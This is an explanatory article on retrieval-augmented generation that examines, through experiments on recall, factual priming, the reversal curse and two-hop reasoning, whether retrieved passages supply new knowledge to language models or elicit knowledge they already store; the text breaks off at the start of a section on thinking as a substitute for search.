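# Retrieval augmentation and whether search supplies knowledge or elicits reasoning

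## How retrieval works and what it could add

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the input of a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The model then answers the question. Without these passages, the model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and stores in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call a test without retrieved passages closed-book.

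Models usually answer more questions correctly with retrieval than without it. The usual explanation is that the passages contain facts the model never learned, or facts that have changed since its training ended. A passage can also raise the score by helping the model recall or better use something it learned in training. The difference matters to a developer who leaves hazardous documents out of the training data to make a model useless for making weapons, because the protection this gives depends on how much of the missing knowledge a search engine can supply.

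### One question through a RAG system

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system is small by today's standards but has all the essential components.

Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. Lewis and colleagues split every article in a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 100-word chunks, which gave 21 million passages. A neural network called an encoder then turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. The encoder came from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) and was trained to give questions vectors close to those of the passages that answer them. The system stores the passage vectors in an index, so this work happens only once.

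When a question arrives, a second encoder turns it into a vector of the same length. The system then ranks the passages by inner product, which it computes by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. If the question's vector were (2, 1), a passage at (3, 1) would score 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 and a passage at (0, 2) would score 2. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, and the index uses shortcuts to avoid comparing the question with all 21 million passages. The system keeps the k highest-scoring passages (five or ten during training), joins each to the question, and passes the results to the generator, a language model that writes the answer piece by piece.

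Each passage may point to a different answer, so the system has to combine them. Write x for the question, y for a possible answer and z for a passage. The probability of the answer is then

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

The first factor is the probability that the retriever assigns to the passage, which grows with its inner product. The second is the probability that the generator writes y given the question and that passage, which is the product of the probabilities of each successive piece of the answer. The equation is approximate because the sum leaves out every passage below the top k. Suppose the question is where an engineer was born, and the retriever assigns probability 0.7 to a biography and 0.3 to a history of the engineer's firm. If the generator writes "Lima" with probability 0.9 after reading the biography and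 0.2 after reading the history, the answer "Lima" has probability 0.7×0.9 + 0.3×0.2 = 0.69.

Training increases this sum for correct answers, without labels showing which passage the retriever should fetch. The retriever therefore learns to give more weight to passages that make the correct answer more probable. Such a passage might state the answer or only help the generator produce an answer already stored in its parameters, and the formula doesn't distinguish between these cases.

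Most later systems skip the joint training. *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (Asai, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a shift towards pasting the retrieved text into the prompt of an existing model. It writes a purely parametric model as y = f(x) and a retrieval-augmented one as y = f(x, z), where z is the retrieved text. In a search agent, as *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) defines it, the model itself repeatedly decides what to search for next, which source to open and when to stop.

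### Supply and elicit

Search *supplies* knowledge when the retrieved text contains something the model needs but does not hold. It *elicits* an ability when it leads the model to use knowledge or reasoning it already had. *Augmented Language Models*, a 2023 survey by Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, drew an early version of this distinction. It separated reasoning strategies, which give a model more steps of computation before it answers, from tools, which can bring in information missing from the weights. The survey reasonably counts a document retriever as a tool, but that classification describes what retrievers are for. Whether a given passage supplied knowledge or elicited an ability depends on the model and varies from question to question.

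Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the same model who held each one, first with an index built from the older Wikipedia and then with one built from the newer. When the index matched the year in question, the model got 70% right for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the 2018 index it named only 12% of the 2016 leaders, and with the 2016 index only 4% of the 2018 leaders. The model's weights never changed, so the answers must have come largely from the index. This is among the clearest evidence in the literature that retrieval supplies knowledge, although the generator's training data may have included many of the names, in which case the index partly helped it choose among names already stored in its weights.

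Lewis and colleagues give an example of retrieval eliciting knowledge the generator already had. They had a variant of their system write a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway. This variant can draw on a different passage for each word. It relied on one passage to start the title *The Sun Also Rises* and on another to start *A Farewell to Arms*, but after the first piece of each title, no passage mattered more than the rest. They then gave the generator the opening of the clue, as far as "The Sun", without any passages. It completed the title, so the passage had only helped start it.

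### Five things a passage can do

Retrieved text can state a fact the model lacks, cue one it has already stored, show a method, confirm a guess, or merely prompt more computation. Stating a missing fact supplies knowledge. Cueing a stored fact and prompting more computation are forms of elicitation, since everything in the answer comes from the model. Showing a method or confirming a guess is partly supply and partly elicitation.

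Deleting the answer from the text a model reads tests how much a system depends on stated facts. Li, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*, did this for systems in which one model rewrites the retrieved passages before another reads them. Designers usually credit the gain from rewriting to better-organized evidence. Li and colleagues blanked out the answer wherever it appeared in the rewritten text, and for comparison blanked out a random stretch of the same length. Over twelve runs, blanking out the answer lowered scores by 28 to 64 points more than blanking out the random stretch, on a 100-point scale of word overlap with the correct answer. The reading models therefore relied on finding the answer in the text. The experiment doesn't show whether they also had it in their weights, because a model that cannot recall a fact and a model that never learned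 it will both fail when the answer is removed. The answer's position also mattered. When the rewritten text lacked the answer, adding it at the very beginning raised the score in ten of the twelve runs, and adding it in the middle lowered the score in nine.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates *cueing* without any search. The study tested how thinking (text that a model generates before its final answer) affects answers to simple factual questions. The researchers collected the facts that Gemini-2.5-Flash mentioned while thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the remaining list to the same model with thinking switched off. The list helped considerably more than filler of similar length. For example, the model failed to name the tenth king of Nepal when it answered immediately, but succeeded when given its own list of the other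 kings. Every fact on such a list came from the model's weights, so the list could not have added new knowledge. A retrieved page on the Nepalese monarchy could work in the same way, and an observer who saw only the improved score would attribute it to information supplied by the page.

A related effect occurs when the retrieved passage restates something from the model's training data. *Latent learning* (2025) argues that retrieval makes learned information available to the more flexible reasoning that models apply to their input. By the definitions above, this is elicitation, even though the passage states the fact explicitly.

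A *method* is harder to classify. A worked solution to a similar problem may teach the model a procedure it lacks, prompt it to use one it has learned but would not otherwise have used, or do some of both. *DRIFT* (2025) describes a system that translates ordinary mathematics into a formal language, which takes both facts about the language and know-how. One of its experiments replaced the retrieved material with what the model wrote from memory. GPT-4.1 scored 13.64% this way on the ProofNet benchmark, compared with 17.38% with retrieval. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored slightly higher from memory than with retrieval on ProofNet but more than 40 points lower on another benchmark, ConNF, so the value of retrieval to the same model varied greatly with the subject.

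*Confirming a guess* sits between supply and elicitation for a different reason. The model comes up with the candidate answer itself, but a retrieved passage gives it grounds for choosing that answer. For example, if a model is asked ten times where the engineer was born, it might answer "Lima" three times and "Quito" seven times. A passage that places the engineer's childhood in Peru may then lead it to favor "Lima".

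Researchers look for such half-available answers with a measure called pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the usual way to estimate it. Draw n answers to a question, at least k of them, and count the c correct ones; the estimate for that question is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

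which is one minus the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. The benchmark's score is the average over questions. For the engineer, n is 10 and c is 3, so pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The estimate assumes that the n answers are independent draws from the model, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out.

Gekhman and colleagues drew 100 closed-book answers per question and found that thinking raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, throughout, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Thinking therefore did more than increase the frequency of answers the model already gave occasionally. However, pass@k also counts lucky guesses, so a model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions has a pass@10 above 99.9%.

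The remaining kind of text helps only by giving the model more computation before it answers. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no thinking, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single copy of the sentence helped less, which suggests that length caused the gain. On the first set, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then declined, and filler never matched real thinking.

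Extra computation has a real effect when it comes from a model's own thinking, but it is a doubtful explanation of what retrieval does in current systems. Irrelevant documents could provide extra computation without useful knowledge, and *The Power of Noise* (2024) reported that adding random documents to four retrieved ones raised accuracy by up to 7 points, a relative gain of 35%. Even sentences of random words helped one model. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the finding under the original conditions, which included older models, a demand for answers of at most five tokens and a hard cut-off at fifteen. With looser limits and ordinary chat prompts, accuracy without the noise went up and the advantage of the noise shrank or vanished. Many of the original errors were answers cut short or badly formed.

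### A hundred questions

An example with invented numbers shows how a single score can mix these functions together. One model answers the same 100 questions under four conditions, and it thinks before answering in all but the first.

| Condition | Right answers (invented) |
|---|---|
| Closed-book, no thinking | 40 |
| Closed-book, with thinking | 52 |
| Thinking, with related passages that lack the answer | 55 |
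| Thinking, with passages that state the needed facts | 80 |

The model gains 12 of the 40 points between the top and bottom rows by thinking without retrieval, so comparing only those two rows overstates what retrieval adds. For those 12 points, the model either already had the knowledge in its weights or guessed well.

The next three points are ambiguous because the passages lack the answer, which suggests they act as a cue, but they can still contain a fact needed to reach it. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, examined real cases of this sort and found that leading models answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the passages did not contain enough to settle the question. They believe that most of these were questions the model could answer closed-book. Others were lucky guesses between two options, or ambiguous questions that the model happened to read as intended.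 In still others, the passage supplied one fact and the model recalled another. For example, one question was which role the star of a certain film played in a television series, and the passage named actresses but not their roles in the series.

The remaining 25 points appear only when the needed facts are on the page, but this doesn't show that retrieval supplied new knowledge, because a model can read a fact off the page whether or not it also has that fact in its weights. A wrong closed-book answer is weak evidence of ignorance. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) attribute many such errors to facts that models have stored but fail to recall. Suppose that for 9 of the 25 questions, the model gives the right answer at least once in 100 closed-book attempts. Some of those answers will be lucky guesses, but for the other questions the passage served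 as a reminder or a confirmation. The model may also have stored some or all of the other 16 facts, even though it never gave the right answer in 100 attempts. If no question went from right to wrong between one row and the next, the four scores are compatible with retrieval having supplied new knowledge for anywhere from 0 to 28 questions.

Retrieval also turns some right answers wrong, so a reported gain is a net figure. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) measures the gains and losses separately for a model with 7 billion weights. Retrieval raised accuracy by 8.0 points on the 81.5% of questions the model had got wrong without it, and lowered accuracy by 51.2 points on the 18.5% it had got right. The overall effect was 0.815×8.0 − 0.185×51.2, a loss of about 3 points. A smaller model lost 64 points on the questions it had got right without retrieval. In the invented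 example, the gain of 40 might likewise be 46 questions gained and 6 lost, in which case retrieval could have supplied knowledge for more questions than the table suggests.

Twenty questions stay wrong even when the prompt contains the needed facts, so missing knowledge cannot explain these failures, but they may not be permanent. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on multi-step chemistry questions, once with all the ideal passages supplied at the start and once with a procedure that alternated searching and reasoning. The ideal passages were constructed to contain the whole route to the answer, yet the alternating procedure did better, by as much as 25.6 percentage points for one model. Since the facts were present either way, at least part of that difference must come from when the model received them and what it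 had worked out by then.

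## Facts a model has stored but cannot recall

Researchers long attributed a model's wrong answers about obscure subjects to gaps in what it had memorized. Mallen, Asai and colleagues supported this view with experiments in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). They built PopQA, 14,000 questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each entry links a subject to an object through a relationship, such as a film to its director, and a template turns the entry into a question. They used monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page to estimate how often people write about it.

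Mallen and colleagues asked ten models the questions without retrieval. Accuracy rose with the popularity of the subject, most clearly in the larger models. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 20 billion weights got 16% right, and GPT-3, the strongest model in the study, got 19%. A model with 2.7 billion weights that received one Wikipedia paragraph per question did better on these questions than GPT-3 did without retrieval. Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models memorize more of the popular facts, but that no practical increase in size would lead them to memorize many of the rare ones. If so, retrieval helps models answer questions about rare facts by supplying those facts.

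However, the experiment counts a fact as memorized only if the model answers correctly, so it would miss facts that the model has stored but doesn't produce. One of its results hints that such facts exist. When models first wrote a background document from memory and then answered with that document in the prompt, smaller models gained little or nothing, but GPT-3 gained considerably. Anything true in the document came from GPT-3's own weights, so missing knowledge probably doesn't explain all of its original errors.

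### Separating storage from recall

In February 2026, Calderon and colleagues published a test that distinguishes facts a model never stored from facts it stored but fails to recall. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. One fact is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

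Two of the ten questions test whether the model has *encoded* the fact, meaning that it can complete the fact when given text like the training text where the fact appeared. In the first, the model is given the opening of the band's Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and continues it. In the second, it is given the same opening followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. Neither prompt contains the answer, and the model has to respond without thinking first.

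The model responds to each question eight times and another model grades the responses. The grade for a question q is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

where c is the number of correct responses and i the number of incorrect ones. Responses too vague to judge don't count. A fact f counts as encoded if

$$\exists\, q \in \mathcal{E}_f : \; g(q) > 0.5$$

where the set E contains the two encoding questions. In words, the model must be right more than half the time on at least one of them. *Knowing* the fact is harder:

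$$\forall\, q \in \mathcal{Q}_f : \; g(q) > 0.5$$

The set Q contains four questions, which the model answers without the article. Two are differently worded questions about who the bassist is, and two are about which band Paterson formed with the others. The fact counts as known only if the model passes all four. If it answers three correctly every time and the fourth correctly on four of eight tries, it fails, because its grade on the fourth is 0.5 and a pass requires more than 0.5.

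Calderon and colleagues asked the models the knowledge questions with and without thinking, and used the results to sort the facts into five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the 13 models. Gemma3 is a family of smaller models from Google, and the number after the name is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Profile | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
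|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall (encoded, known without thinking) | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking (encoded, known only with thinking) | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure (encoded, not known even with thinking) | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure (neither encoded nor known) | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding (not encoded, known with thinking) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

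Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, two of the leading models when the study appeared, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall 25.8% of all the facts and GPT-5 failed to recall 33.7% (the sum of the second and third rows). Thinking recovered more than half of these. Across all the models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the model did not know directly, but less than 20% of the facts it had not encoded. Increasing model size mostly improved storage. Between the smallest and largest Gemma3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

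Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking but only 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. Its trouble with rare facts was therefore mostly in recalling them. Mallen and colleagues' explanation, that models lack the knowledge, may still have been largely right for the models of 2022 and have become outdated as models grew. Gemma3-4B, which is close in size to several of the models they studied, had encoded only 43% of the facts, and the gap in encoding between popular and rare facts was much wider for small models than for frontier ones.

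The measured size of the recall problem depends partly on how the two tests are designed. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it answers either of two encoding questions correctly, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it answers all four knowledge questions correctly. Both encoding questions ask for the bassist, while half of the knowledge questions ask for the band, and models often do worse when a question reverses the order in which they learned a fact (the "reversal curse"). GPT-5 failed the full knowledge test for about 35% of the facts it had encoded. The figure falls to 17% if only the two knowledge questions with the same answer as the encoding questions count. The lower figure is the safer estimate of how often GPT-5 can produce an answer when given the article but not without it.

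The encoding test may also give too much help, because it shows the model about 100 words of the article, which can narrow down the answer enough for a good guess. Calderon and colleagues discarded answers that looked easy to guess, and they turned thinking off so that the model could not work out the answer in writing. These precautions work better for some facts than for others. A model that has stored nothing about Love and Money is unlikely to guess "Bobby Paterson", but it has a fair chance of guessing a country.

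Using Wikipedia also limits the result, because developers are likely to favor it when they assemble training data. The filters removed more than half of the 5,000 candidate facts, mainly to keep only questions with a single clear answer. The 95–98% figure therefore applies to encyclopedic facts with clear answers. Calderon and colleagues warn that the findings may not carry over to other texts, and there is little reason to expect such high rates for an unpublished laboratory protocol or the details of a specialist manual.

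### Why thinking helps

Naming a bassist involves nothing to work out, so it is unclear why thinking should help a model do it. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations: thinking might make answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right; it might let the model infer the answer from other facts; or it might help the model recall the fact itself. The models trained to think became more consistently right, which more variety would not explain. The Gemma3 models, which think only when prompted to reason step by step, became less consistent, so variety may explain their gains. Inference is harder to rule out. The main arguments against it are that the questions need only one step and that thinking helped far more with encoded facts.

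Gekhman and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly, with 1,000 questions from each of two benchmarks. SimpleQA-Verified has realistic, difficult factual questions, and EntityQuestions fills in templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step. Thinking did not help more on those that need multiple steps, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

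Part of the benefit came from computation alone, since Gemini-2.5-Flash also gained from the repeated "Let me think." filler. A single "Let me think." also puts the model in thinking mode but helped less than the long filler, so the gain can't be explained just by the model having had more practice in that mode during training. For example, the model gave 2019 as the year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. It still got the year wrong after one "Let me think." but gave the correct year, 2018, after the long filler.

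The content of the thinking mattered more. Gekhman and colleagues use the term *factual priming* for the help the model got from facts it had recalled, such as the list of Nepalese kings. In a second version of that experiment, they left thinking mode on but replaced the model's thinking with a list of such facts. On EntityQuestions, the model did as well as it did with full thinking, although the list was far shorter.

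The researchers removed every statement from these lists that linked the correct answer to the question, but the answer could still appear in other facts, which might have suggested it to the model. They therefore also tried removing every fact that mentioned the answer. The lists then helped less but still clearly beat filler of similar length, so related facts help even when none of them contains the answer.

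Priming can also fail, because a model sometimes invents the facts it "recalls". Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in 100 thinking traces per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of the traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

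Hard questions probably produce both more invented facts and more wrong answers, so these gaps overstate the harm. To allow for this, the researchers compared traces for the same question, plotting the success rate of traces with a false fact against that of clean traces and fitting a line. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no effect. This evidence is weaker than it looks because some of the rates come from as few as ten traces, and that much noise would flatten the line even if false facts did no harm.

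A simulation suggests that selecting traces by the facts they state improves accuracy modestly. Choosing only traces that stated some facts raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and also requiring all the facts to be correct raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 58.4% and then to 59.8%. The correctness requirement accounted for only 1.1 to 1.4 points of these gains.

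### Cues from outside the model

If a list of related facts can prompt a model to recall an answer, a search result might do the same with fewer invented facts. Neither study tested this. In the priming experiment, the model had generated the facts itself during an earlier attempt at the question. A search engine selects passages for their similarity to the question, and these may be much worse cues.

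The encoding test of Calderon and colleagues comes closer to retrieval, since it gives the model a passage on the right subject that stops before the answer. GPT-5 failed the matching questions for 17% of encoded facts, but it produced the answers when given such passages. However, the passages came from the original articles, which GPT-5 had probably seen in training, whereas a search engine will often return a different text on the same subject.

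Two studies from late 2026 used much smaller cues. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started the model's response with the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish it. They excluded single-token answers, because the cue would have been the whole answer. Across 16 open models, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the closed-book errors on English questions. A random first token made every model less accurate, so the benefit depended on which token was given.

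The first token narrows down the possible answers, so some of the corrected errors may be good guesses. But Sok and colleagues found that the models could solve most of the corrected questions in at least some attempts with thinking. The models also continued a correct start more confidently than a wrong start of the same kind to which they had assigned equal probability. However, when the researchers had a model try different first characters without knowing the answer, it gained little, because it favored its own wrong start. This would explain why an outside hint can succeed when further attempts by the model fail.

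Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, asked six models for the word that fits a definition. Whenever a model had failed 21 times, they told it the first letter. In English, the rate of correct answers was 50 percentage points higher with the letter than in another round of attempts without it. With a wrong letter, the rate was lower than with no letter. For example, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times when the right word was "unilateralism". Told that the word began with "u", it gave the right answer in all 20 attempts.

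Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their controls cannot separate recalling a word from searching for any word that fits both the definition and the letter. Either way, the model supplied the rest of the word, so the letter elicited something the model already had. But we can infer little about search from the size of the effect, because a retrieved passage that lacks the answer will rarely reveal its first letter, and related facts narrow down the answer much less.

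### Training for better recall

Developers can also improve recall without giving the model a cue. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model had to answer without thinking first and was rewarded only for correct answers. The researchers removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions, so that training would not teach the tested facts.

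Closed-book accuracy rose by about 27% on average in relative terms. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google queries, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy improved from 30.2% to 46.4%. Standard fine-tuning on the correct answers left it slightly below its starting point, at 29.5%.

Yang and colleagues then looked at which errors the training had fixed. Before training, they had sampled 128 answers to each question. Of the questions the model had previously got wrong, the trained model answered about 52% correctly where 9 to 16 of the samples had been correct. Where none had been correct, it still got 6–13% right. Some of these may be better guesses, because training on thousands of questions can teach a model what kind of answer people usually expect. But with up to 256 attempts per question, the untrained model nearly matched the trained one, as one would expect if training had mostly made answers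 the model could already produce more likely.

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-20B, a model that thinks before it answers, on trivia questions. The share of its TriviaQA answers that exactly matched the expected answer rose from 36.5% to 63.6%. Most of that gain came from how the answers were phrased. When a second model extracted the answer from each response before grading, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. On Natural Questions, which the model had not trained on, it rose by 4.2 points. The thinking traces grew only slightly longer and did not look better reasoned. Often the trained model just stated the correct answer earlier. Ma and Hewitt suggest that the right thinking for recall is whatever brings out the memory, whether or not it makes sense to a reader.

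These results make it harder to measure what search adds. Two models could store the same facts but score 10 or 15 points apart on closed-book tests because one was better trained to recall them. If both then read the answers from retrieved pages, search would appear to give more knowledge to the model with worse recall, even though it already stored the same facts.

Training for recall has limits. On SimpleQA, the models of Yang and colleagues started at 4–5% and did not meaningfully improve with their method, and the model of Ma and Hewitt gained only 0.6 points. Reinforcement learning needs an occasional correct answer to reward, so it can fail both when a model has never stored the facts and when it has stored them but almost never produces them.

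## The same fact in the prompt and in the weights

A model can state a fact correctly and still fail a question that requires using it. Often it succeeds once the fact appears in its prompt. A retrieved passage can therefore raise the score even when the model could already state everything in it. This goes further than the recall failures above, where the model could not produce the fact without the passage.

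Most experiments on this use invented facts. Researchers rarely know whether a real fact appeared in a model's training data, or in what form, but a model can only have learned an invented fact from the documents they gave it.

### One fact in reverse

A model trained on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" may learn to say who Daphne Barrington is but still be unable to say who directed *A Journey Through Time*. When the sentence is in its prompt, it can easily answer both questions.

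The cause probably lies in how models learn. Since they learn to predict what comes next, this sentence trains the model to produce the film after the name and never the name after the film. In probability theory the two are linked. Write n for the right name, n′ for another name and d for the description. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p(n \mid d)}{p(n' \mid d)} = \frac{p(d \mid n)}{p(d \mid n')} \cdot \frac{p(n)}{p(n')}$$

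If the two names are equally common and the film is 1,000 times more probable after Barrington's name than after the other name, then Barrington's name should be 1,000 times more probable than the other name after the film. But a language model computes these two ratios from different prompts, so they are not guaranteed to match.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed how differently a model can handle the same fact in its prompt and in its weights. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (continued its training on a small set of new documents) on descriptions of fictitious celebrities. Thirty celebrities appeared with the name first and thirty with the description first, each in 30 wordings. Others appeared in both orders, so the model had a chance to learn that such sentences can be reversed.

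| Order in training | Correct in the same order (%) | Correct in the reverse order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50% figure is low partly because descriptions are harder to match word for word than names. When the model was trained with the name before the description and then had to produce the name from the description, it gave the right name about the same probability as a random one.

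Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had correctly named, it could name the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son when given her name. This evidence is weaker, because GPT-4 may have been trained to withhold information about private individuals. However, Llama-1 models without such training showed the same pattern.

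### Two facts learned separately

A two-hop question requires one fact to find the subject of another. Suppose Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. To answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", a model has to get from Russ to Hay and then from Hay to Showing, and the question never mentions Hay.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 such chains and fine-tuned four models on them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The two facts in a chain always appeared in separate documents. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so the models could learn the task. They tested the models on the other 243.

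The models answered questions about the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate step, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

The result changed when the two facts appeared together. Without fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B immediately answered some two-hop questions when its prompt contained both facts mixed in with the facts from ten other chains. A fine-tuned version also answered some when both facts had been in the same training document.

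The order in which the facts are stored does not seem to explain the models' failure. Order could matter because a model processes text through its layers in a fixed sequence, so it cannot use the second fact if that fact is stored in an earlier layer than the first. But if facts were spread across the layers at random, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and the models should have answered about half of the questions. Balesni and colleagues also forced the facts into the right layers, and accuracy stayed at chance.

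They suspect instead that the model learns "Hay" in two unconnected roles, as the output that follows from Russ in one fact and as the input that leads to Showing in the other. The internal state that makes the model write "Hay" may not help it look up where Hay was born. Once a search engine or the model itself has put the word in the context, the model can read it as an input.

The failure was less severe when one of the facts was real. In another experiment, a model learned that a fictional person's favorite programming language was Scala, and was then asked who created that person's favorite language, without Scala being mentioned. Across 17 sets of such questions, it got about 20% right without writing anything first. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests a reason: models handle new two-hop questions reliably when the second step stays within what their training covered,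 and fail otherwise, even when they know both facts. Models have probably had plenty of practice with ordinary text in getting from Scala to its creator as part of a longer thought, but none in getting from Hay to Showing.

### Learning the documents or reading them

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the same documents in its prompt, using the same questions to test both.

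The model was nearly perfect on the fictitious celebrities from the reversal experiment when the documents were in its prompt, but scored close to zero after fine-tuning. The test compared the probability of the right name with those of three wrong ones, so guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse than that because it always gave a higher probability to names it had been trained to produce.

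The gap was smaller for a taxonomy that Lampinen and colleagues built. It had 110 categories, based on real animals and objects but with nonsense names, and was described in 2,200 short articles. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. The researchers think the model could use related facts instead of reversing a statement. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings can associate eagles with birds without reversing the statement that birds include eagles. Having the articles in the prompt still worked better, both for reversals and for conclusions that combine two facts, but it helped very little when the articles gave only one fact about a category and the model had to infer everything else.

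The model also performed worse as the prompt grew, so for the largest sets the researchers included only a random eighth of the documents. A search engine that picks out a few relevant passages should avoid much of this decline.

A model can store a reversed fact in its weights if the training text states it. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the documents and write down what followed from them, then added these inferences to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set often worked better than putting the original documents in the prompt. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studies another remedy, training a model to fill in words missing from anywhere in a sentence. This improves reversals only when the model has had to predict the name itself, and the model seems to store the two directions as separate entries. Both remedies add the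 missing direction during training, but they don't make the model better at reversing a fact it has seen in only one direction.

### Retrieving what the model has already studied

A developer can't write out every conclusion that someone might later need. Retrieval avoids this problem by supplying the original document when someone asks the question. *Latent learning* tested this with documents from the model's own training data, so the model had already been trained on all of the retrieved text.

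One experiment used codebooks that each matched 40 input symbols to output symbols. Some training documents listed a codebook's entries, and others used it to encode a message. For certain codebooks, the researchers left some entries out of every encoded message, so the model saw them only in the list. After training, the model could recite the list, and it could encode messages with those entries when the list was in its prompt. Without the list in its prompt, it scored close to zero on messages made up of those entries.

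The researchers then trained and tested a model with retrieval, placing at least one relevant training document in its prompt along with some irrelevant ones. The model now did very well on these messages and on a separate test of reversed facts. Irrelevant documents alone made little difference, so the benefit did not come from longer input. This is the clearest evidence so far that retrieval can elicit reasoning, because it put knowledge the model already had into the prompt, where the model could reason with it.

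Two features of the design made the task easier than it would be in practice. The researchers chose the relevant document themselves, but a real search engine might miss it. They also included training documents that demonstrated how to use information within a single text, such as a codebook followed by a message encoded with it. Without these examples, accuracy fell to about 12% on reversals and 6% on codebooks, even with the right document in the prompt. Commercial models have had far more training in using their prompts than these small models, which the researchers trained from scratch.

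Retrieval helped less with harder tasks. In a maze, a simulated agent had to reach objects it had often passed but never been sent to find. Retrieving its earlier journeys helped, but it still reached these objects much less often than familiar goals. Turning an old route into a new one takes many correct steps, compared with only one for reversing a fact.

Having the facts in the prompt isn't always enough, even for simple questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, three statements of the form "A was born in the same year as B", and a question that required combining two of these facts. When the models had to answer without writing out any steps, none reliably beat a one-in-three guess. To answer such questions from retrieved facts, models like these would also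 need to reason in steps before answering.

### Thinking as a substitute for search

A model that writes down what it knows before answering puts those facts in its own prompt, so thinking might have the same benefit as retrieving them.

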